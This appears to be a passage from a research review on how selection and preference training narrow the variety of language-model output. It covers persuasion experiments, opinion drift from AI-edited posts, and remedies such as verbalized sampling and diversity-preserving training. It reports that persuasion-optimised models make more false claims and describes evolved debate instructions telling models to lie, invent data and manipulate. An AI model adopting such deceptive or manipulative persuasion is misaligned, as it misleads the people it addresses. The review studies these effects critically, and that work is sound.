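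The strategy also made the models less accurate. Telling one version of GPT-4o to use facts reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%. The errors seem to be a by-product, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. False claims can therefore become more common without anyone rewarding them, as they did with the trained models in *Moloch's Bargain*.

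In later experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) found that models changed opinions 4.1 points more than elite debaters did, even after the debaters had practised against the model that beat them. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human writing speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the debaters.

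More claims help, but the experiments don't show why. Each claim may add a little to the persuasive effect, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People may also treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. A model needs varied arguments to persuade well under the first two explanations, but under the third it could do well by restating a few.

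The participants were also poor at noticing errors. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up. Selection based on readers' reactions is therefore unlikely to filter out false claims.

### How much tailoring helps

The evidence suggests that one good appeal often works for many groups, so a narrow pool of appeals may still persuade a wide range of people. In the 2025 political experiments, personalisation never added more than one point, whether the researchers put the person's views in the prompt or used them in training.

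Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested the effect of tailoring on short posts that asked for donations to cancer charities. GPT-4.5 and human writers wrote generic posts and posts tailored to 24 groups, defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. In two experiments with about 650 Americans each, every participant saw six posts and divided a ten-cent bonus among the charities and themselves. Some posts matched the participant's group, some were generic, and some were for a very different group.

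People rated the model's generic and personalised posts about equally persuasive. In the second experiment, generic posts averaged 4.94 out of 7 and personalised posts 4.93, while posts written for the wrong group averaged 4.55. The model had therefore adapted its text enough for a mismatch to make it less persuasive, but better audience fit may add little persuasion over a generic post.

The effect of personalisation on donations was less clear. In the first experiment, personalised posts had no significant benefit over generic ones. In the second, personalised posts received 13.7% of the bonus and generic posts 11.1%, with human and model posts combined. The human writers in the second experiment wrote for people like themselves, while the model's posts were the same as in the first. The extra donations might have come mainly from the human posts, but the data can't establish this.

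Tailoring to personality has also had mixed results. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 to write phone advertisements for people who scored high on openness or neuroticism. Open people who saw the advertisement written for them rated the phone 4.14 out of 5, while other people who saw it rated the phone 3.71. There was no such benefit for neuroticism. The result for openness is uncertain because open people may like new phones more regardless of the advertisement.

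The researchers then tested untargeted advertisements based on general principles such as authority and popularity. Of 800 participants, 59.1% preferred the model's advertisement to the human one, with little difference between age groups or between men and women. Each participant compared only one pair, and there was apparently only one pair for each of the four principles, so the result depends heavily on those particular advertisements. Still, the result shows that the same text and image can appeal to quite different groups.

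When models do tailor text, they may change the framing more than the argument. In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) had three models write 1,320 short messages about energy for people of different ages and genders. The prompts also set the region, the theme and which side to support, which limited how much the models could change the substance.

All three models hedged less when writing for men. Messages for men and younger people tended to be more assertive, while those for women and older people emphasised warmth and care. Some messages named their audience, as in "Men aged 45–64". One model wrote "Your grandkids and wallet will thank you" for older women and "Our health and wallets will thank us" for younger women. These look like stock framings around a shared appeal, although Islam didn't compare the arguments themselves or test the messages on readers. A company could receive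 hundreds of personalised slogans this way that give only a few different reasons to buy its phone.

### One model editing many people's posts

A model can also influence opinion without anyone using it to persuade. If millions of people ask the same model to polish their posts, even a slight change in the same direction could affect what everyone reads.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to write or improve posts on 13 contested topics while preserving their meaning. Classifiers scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). When Gemma 3 12B improved real posts on six of these topics, it moved them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. Models from the other families mostly moved posts in similar directions, so using several companies' models would provide little protection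 against this shift.

The researchers then worked out what might happen in a social network. In a simple version of their model, editing changes an opinion x to

edited opinion = m × x + (1 − m) × ν

where ν is the opinion towards which the model pulls posts and m is how much of the original opinion survives. Editing therefore shrinks the difference between any two posts to m times its original size. People then update their own opinions using

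new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average edited opinion of the people they follow

where λ is how stubborn they are. If everyone uses the model, everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the eventual change in average opinion is

long-run shift = one-off shift × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Suppose the average opinion is 0.40, ν is 0.80 and m is 0.9. Editing everyone's posts once moves the average to 0.44. With repeated editing, the average eventually reaches 0.48 if λ is 0.3 and 0.59 if λ is 0.1. In the second case, a population that was mostly against something ends up mildly in favour. The change accumulates because people respond to edited posts, write new posts that reflect their changed opinions, and have the model edit those too.

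In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with 60% using Gemma, the long-run shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift, though it could still be small in absolute terms. The result depends heavily on how stubborn the researchers assumed users to be. The edits to posts are well documented, but their effect on public opinion is still a prediction because the simulations didn't measure changes in real people's opinions.

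Whoever runs a model can also change which positions its text favors, and a single instruction can affect what many readers see. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the instructions behind a feature on the social network X that uses the model Grok to explain posts. For posts about abortion, Grok's explanations supported the writer's position more often when the writer was pro-life than pro-choice. When the researchers removed an instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives", the difference was no longer statistically significant.

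### Does sameness make manipulation weaker?

Repetition could weaken an argument's effect. Someone who discusses a tax with three models may hear nearly the same case each time, so the second and third conversations would add little. But people often prefer what is familiar, so a repeated argument might seem more convincing. None of these experiments compared repeated exposure to one argument with exposure to several different ones.

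The persuasive effect of one conversation fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from their 2026 experiments again after five to ten months and found that the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Lasting influence may therefore depend on how often people hear an argument, and copying one appeal widely is an easy way to repeat it.

The limited benefit of tailoring also suggests that a persuader loses little by using the same appeal for everyone. The public may lose more, because they hear fewer reasons and could all receive the same false claim. A single correction can answer every copy of a shared claim, though it may not reach the same people.

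Sameness might make persuasive text easier to detect, but the existing evidence comes from a different task. Modzelewski and colleagues built Persuaficial, a collection of about 65,000 persuasive texts that models wrote in six languages, and asked four models to decide whether individual texts were persuasive. The table gives the F₁ scores for English. F₁ combines the share of persuasive texts a detector finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

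| Persuasive text | GPT-4.1 Mini's score on news | Average change from human text, all English tests |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.74 | – |
| Paraphrased by a model | 0.70 | −0.7% |
| Made more forceful by a model | 0.81 | +5.3% |
| Written freely by a model from a one-sentence summary | 0.90 | +9.8% |
| Made subtler by a model | 0.40 | −20.4% |

Models' usual persuasive style is fairly easy to recognise, but a request for subtlety can hide it. The subtle versions may also have been less persuasive, but the researchers didn't measure their effect on readers. Detectors did poorly on arguments from Reddit, scoring between 0.62 and 0.67 on human text. A detector that called every text persuasive would score 0.67, because half the texts in each test were persuasive.

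These detectors process one text at a time, so they can't find an argument that recurs across thousands of texts. The models' texts also had a wider vocabulary and fewer repeated words than the human ones, which makes each text look varied on its own. Finding a repeated appeal would require comparing arguments across texts, as Kim and colleagues did. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether the texts came from a coordinated campaign, because models from five companies produce the same arguments without coordination.

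Readers might also learn to recognise and discount model-written text. In the advertising experiment, people who correctly identified the model's advertisement were 21.2 percentage points less likely to prefer it. But people may have guessed that the advertisement they disliked came from a model, so this doesn't prove that recognition reduced its appeal. Evidence on labels is mixed. The survey by Noels and colleagues includes a study in which labelling political arguments as AI-generated could make them less persuasive, while Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labels had no such effect.

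## Ways to keep variety under selection

A remedy can act when a model writes drafts, when developers train it, when judges pick winners, or when several models share the work. Most published tests cover a single round of selection, so the formulas from earlier sections are often the only guide to what happens after many rounds.

Those formulas suggest that starting with more varied drafts does little by itself to preserve variety. In the earlier pool of twenty equally common ideas, one idea won 55% of its contests and gradually took over. Starting with forty ideas would delay the takeover by only seven or eight rounds.

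### Raising the temperature

The easiest remedy is to raise the temperature, but this flattens the probability distribution at every step, including steps where only one or two tokens make sense. If it raises the chance of a nonsensical token from 0.1% to 1% per step, the chance that an eight-token slogan contains at least one rises from 0.8% to 8%. For a 200-token story, it rises from 18% to 87%. Slogans can therefore be sampled at a higher temperature than stories.

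Slocum and colleagues set the temperature to 1.4 for a model trained by DPO. One of its two-sentence stories about a doctor began normally, then broke down into invented words and fragments of code.

Moderate temperatures are safer but may add little variety if the model strongly favours a few answers. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 separate requests for one travel destination produced only two airports. The answers were extremely concentrated at both temperatures tested, 0.2 and 1.0.

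### Asking for several answers with probabilities

In the same test, a single request for many destinations and their probabilities produced 34 or 35 destinations. That count exaggerates the improvement because a list tends to avoid repeats, but the effective number of destinations, calculated from the stated probabilities, was still 16 to 19.

Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling to get around typicality bias. In the standard version, the user asks the model for five responses and a probability for each. The user can also ask for only unlikely responses, such as those with a probability below 10%, and lowering that limit increases variety.

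Their explanation is that a model gives the most typical response to whatever it is asked, so a request for one joke produces a very familiar joke, while a request for a distribution of jokes produces a range that may resemble what the model learned in pretraining. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution over US states, its average stated probabilities were close to how often each state appeared in a large pretraining corpus.

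In tests on poems, stories and jokes, the average distance between text embeddings was 1.6 to 2.1 times as large with verbalized sampling as with ordinary requests. People also rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One text per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

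For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. The probabilities seem to matter more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also found that asking once for as many answers as possible gave a more varied set than asking for one or two at a time.

Verbalized sampling can change ideas as well as wording. Given the opening "Without a goodbye", the ordinary prompt produced three stories in which a woman named Elara leaves her partner. Verbalized sampling produced stories about a friend's farewell email, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

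Quality fell somewhat with both kinds of list, but less for larger models, which also gained more variety. Asking the model to reason first, or to produce the list over several turns, avoided this loss and improved the larger models' writing. Very long lists lowered quality, so a company that needs 150 slogans would do better to make thirty requests for five slogans each than one request for all 150.

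Verbalized sampling preserves much of a model's variety after preference training. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from Tülu 3, a family of open models, as an average embedding distance. The pretrained model scored 45.4%. After preference training with DPO, ordinary requests scored 10.8% and verbalized sampling about 30%. This shows that the trained model could still produce many of the alternatives, but the experiment didn't test repeated selection. If a company's judges prefer familiar slogans, they will still discard the unusual ones.

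### Does training have to change?

Jiang and colleagues concluded from the Artificial Hivemind experiments that developers need to change how they train models, because min-p sampling left most of the repetition in place. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampling rule's failure is weak evidence about other remedies. They add that human ratings collected by min-p's own developers show no clear gain in diversity, and that Jiang and colleagues tested no change to training.

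They then tried five new wordings of the metaphor request on twelve topics and fifteen models. One asked for a creative metaphor, another told the model to be a poet known for startling imagery, and a third told it to avoid whatever most language models would write. Each wording beat the original on about 80% to 92% of the comparisons between embedding measures.

The poet prompt had the largest effect. It raised the effective number of independent directions in the pooled embeddings from 44 to 120, and the average for a single model from 17 to 29. Longer answers can't explain this, because the poet prompt produced the shortest answers.

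The evidence for more ideas is much weaker. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The labelling model also failed to classify many of the new answers. These may contain the most original ideas or may just be hard to follow, and nobody rated their quality.

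Schaeffer and colleagues are right that the min-p result doesn't justify changing training. Their test shows that prompts can vary the wording and make a dominant idea less common, but it doesn't show whether prompts can restore the full range of ideas. Companies that run models could add such instructions automatically, so users wouldn't have to.

### Separating variety from loyalty to the reference model

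Slocum and colleagues changed preference training itself. The usual KL penalty does two jobs at once. It rewards the model for spreading its probability over many texts, and it penalises texts that the reference model finds unlikely. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each job its own weight. The model maximises

average reward + α × H(π) − β × H(π, π_ref)

Here H(π) is the entropy of the trained model's distribution, which is higher when the probability is more spread out. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln π_ref(y) over texts that the trained model writes. When α equals β, this is ordinary preference training. The ideal solution is

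π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

Raising α weakens the effect of small differences in reward and also flattens the reference model's output distribution. If α is twice β, a text that the reference model produces nine times as often as another with the same reward becomes only three times as common.

In Soft Preference Learning, the ratio α/β works like a temperature applied to whole texts. Ordinary temperature rescales each token separately, so it can make a clumsy text more likely than a good one. Soft Preference Learning keeps texts in the same order of probability and only narrows the gaps between them. Bad texts still gain probability, and there are many of them, so quality eventually falls.

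Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way and compared it with DPO at various temperatures. They plotted each of three quality measures against each of three diversity measures. Their method gave a better trade-off than ordinary temperature on all nine plots, and beat every other sampling rule they tried, including min-p, on six. The model's output never became mostly nonsense, even at very high α.

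The benefit depends on how many attempts the user can make. With 128 attempts at each hard grade-school maths problem, the method solved 10% more than DPO, presumably because it tried more approaches. DPO did better on easy and medium problems. A company that wants one reliable slogan may therefore prefer ordinary training, while a company choosing among hundreds of slogans has more to gain from variety.

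The formula also suggests that the method would keep working under repeated training. Suppose 60% of judges prefer A to B, the first reference model writes A and B equally often, and each trained model becomes the next reference model. With β = 0.1, A's share in the ideal solution is as follows.

| α | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary training) | 98% | 99.97% | 100% |
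| 0.2 | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 73% | 73% |

Ordinary training multiplies the odds of A by the same factor every round, so B eventually disappears. When α is larger than β, each round also weakens the effect of earlier rounds, and the odds settle at (0.6/0.4) raised to the power 1/(α − β). Slocum and colleagues tested only one round, so this long-run protection is a prediction, and it assumes that the judges' preferences stay the same.

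### Fine-tuning on the range of human answers

More variety isn't always an improvement. A model that simulates voters should disagree with itself about as often as voters disagree with one another. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure this with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question match:

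C(p) = Σ pₖ²

The collision ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by people's. A ratio above 1 means the model is less varied than people. If people split 50/50 between two answers, their collision probability is 0.5. A model that splits 90/10 has a collision probability of 0.82, so R is 1.64.

Skobelev and colleagues tested four small models on questions from three large opinion surveys, giving each model a demographic group to represent. Three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the two Gemma models wrote solutions that were more alike than people's, while the two Qwen models wrote more varied ones.

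After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples of people's survey answers, every model had a median ratio within 10% of 1 on every survey. The programs also moved towards the human level, some from above and some from below.

Small datasets could make matters worse. Qwen3.5-2B began close to the human level, but early fine-tuning on one survey raised its ratio to 2.22. Skobelev and colleagues explain such results with a formula for the average ratio over repeated training runs:

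average R = 1 + (variance + squared bias + 2 × Σ pₖbₖ) / C(p)

The variance is how much the fitted probabilities differ between runs, and bₖ is the average error in the probability of answer k. The first two terms can only make the model look less varied than people. The last is negative if the model gives too little probability to common answers, which can make it too varied. All three shrink as the model learns the true distribution. The gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from people's distribution to the model's, so a model that imitates people closely must be about as varied as they are.

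An R of 1 doesn't show that a model's answers match people's. If 70% of people choose A and the model chooses B 70% of the time, R is exactly 1 even though the model favors the opposite answer. Similarly, an R near 1 for slogans wouldn't show that the model had recovered people's ideas. The company would also need many slogans written by people, probably more than the number of examples the survey experiments needed, because a slogan can take far more forms than a multiple-choice answer.

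Further preference training could undo the calibration, because its ideal solution still amplifies whatever judges prefer. *PRISM* (2026) reports that variety in maths and code lasted through later reinforcement learning when a model was first trained to offer several correct approaches on demand, whereas standard fine-tuning was followed by collapse. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) similarly ties different kinds of answer to explicit markers. Rewards for correctness don't favour one correct approach over another, so *PRISM*'s result may not hold when judges prefer a particular style.

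### Keeping the best text of each kind

The selection rule can protect variety directly. A quality-diversity archive sorts texts into categories and keeps the best in each, instead of the best overall. If the slogan company had ten categories, such as battery life, privacy and price, it could keep two slogans from each. The only slogan about battery life would then survive even if it ranked 21st out of 150.

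Selecting the best slogans from each category need not lower quality much. Suppose there are ten categories of 15 slogans, all equally good on average. The two best from each category would average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.6 for the top 20 overall. Quality drops more if some categories are weak, because their slots go to slogans that would otherwise not be selected.

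An archive guarantees variety only between categories. Within each category, judges still select the slogans they prefer, and drift is faster because the pool is smaller. Two equally common phrasings would coexist for about 21 rounds in a category of 15 slogans, compared with 208 in an undivided pool of 150. An archive also doesn't protect ideas that fit none of its categories.

### Debate strategies selected for persuasion or truth

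Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, used such an archive to evolve instructions for debaters. They began with 35 short instructions, five in each of seven categories, including rationality, emotional appeal and deception. In every match, two copies of a model read a story and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. A judge model that hadn't seen the story chose between them.

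After each generation, the bottom half of every category was removed, and a model wrote new instructions based on the survivors. This continued for 20 generations. One category, inept persuasion, kept its worst instructions as a check.

The researchers ran the process with two goals. Selection for persuasion rewarded an instruction for winning debates, whether or not its side was right. Selection for truth rated pairs of instructions by how often their debates led the judge to the correct answer.

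The main measure was the generalization gap, which is accuracy on the training questions minus accuracy on new ones. Selection for persuasion produced a smaller gap than selection for truth in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of training questions. The biggest difference, nearly 14 percentage points, came from the smallest model with three training questions, where selection for truth can easily reward instructions that happen to suit those three. With 100 questions, the differences were at most about 3 points, and selection for truth had the smaller gap in one of the three models.

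Instructions that taught the model nothing would also have a gap near zero, so a small gap doesn't imply high accuracy. Selection for persuasion often matched or beat selection for truth on new questions. But in one run, deception overtook rationality as the highest-rated category in the last two generations, and Reedi and colleagues warn against using persuasion as the only goal.

The average distance between the evolved instructions was 0.366, compared with 0.296 for instructions that a model wrote from the original examples without evolution. This is weak evidence that the archive preserved variety. The score covers all the instructions generated during the run, so it includes the growth of prompts from about ten words to more than 200. It also appears to include the deliberately bad category. A better control would have run the same evolution with one ranking for all the instructions.

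An archive can preserve a category but still lose most of the variety within it, as happened with deception. The first five instructions in that category included "You lie", "You invent data" and "You try to manipulate". By generation 20, all five told the debater to present itself as a leading authority, in nearly the same words. Because the same family of models wrote the instructions, debated and judged, it is unclear how much of this came from selection and how much from the way these models tend to write.

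### Making common texts harder to keep

Another kind of rule penalises a text for being common, which avoids having to reserve places for fixed categories. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) uses one in a training loop where a model writes its own practice questions. A judge compares each new question with K others drawn at random from the same batch, and rejects it if any of them is the same type of exercise. If a share p of the other questions are of that type, then

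chance of passing ≈ (1 − p)^K

With K = 8, a question passes 66% of the time if its type makes up 5% of the batch, but only 17% of the time if it makes up 20%. With K = 16, these chances fall to 44% and 3%. The rule gets stricter as a type spreads, so it keeps working over many rounds, unlike a one-off increase in variety. However, when a type is common, the rule rejects good questions of that type along with bad ones.

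The kind of variety the rule protects depends on which features it compares. To get varied rewrites of requests to email assistants, *Lost in the Request* (2026) had a model write six candidates at a time and kept the one whose opening words had appeared least often. This keeps the rewrites from all starting the same way, but the same method applied to slogans could produce 150 different openings for the same idea.

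### Using several models

The slogan company could also collect drafts from more than one model. Liu and colleagues tested 18 open models on requests with many possible answers, asking each model for 50 answers. They added up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divided by the highest possible total. On 1,000 requests from real users, the best single model scored 23.8%. Choosing the best model for each request would have scored 33.0%, but this requires knowing the results in advance.

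A program trained to predict the best model reached 26.3%, but on a different set of requests its advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. Splitting the work between the two best models gave no improvement on the test requests.

Most of the possible gain from choosing the best model for each request came from better answers rather than additional ideas. The best single model, which had only a billion parameters, gave 42.6 distinct answers per request, with an average quality of 2.9. Choosing the best model for each request gave 38.8 distinct answers, with an average quality of 4.4.

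Using several models instead of one may matter more when the models learn from generated text. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After training, the models wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among the models for the next round. They repeated this ten times and measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

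A single model did best at first because it had the most data, but it deteriorated quickly. Averaged over all ten rounds, performance was best with four models. When the models were nearly three times as large, the best number of models rose to 16. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text helped, especially when there was only one model, but barely changed the best number.

Hodel and West suggest that a model learns little from text like its own, but that another model's text can fill in what it has missed. Splitting the data among models also reduces how much generated text each one trains on per round, which limits the damage once that text becomes poor.

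The experiment measured prediction, so it doesn't show that more ideas survived. It also had no judges picking winners. If every model in a group learned from the same winners, they could all converge on the same favourite, although separate feedback from different audiences might keep them different.

Counting models can also overstate how different they are. Hodel and West give four equally common models an effective number of four, which treats them as completely distinct. If every pair had a similarity of 0.8, the four models' Vendi score would be only 1.8. Since models from different companies already give similar answers, buying slogans from four of them may add much less protection than the experiment suggests.
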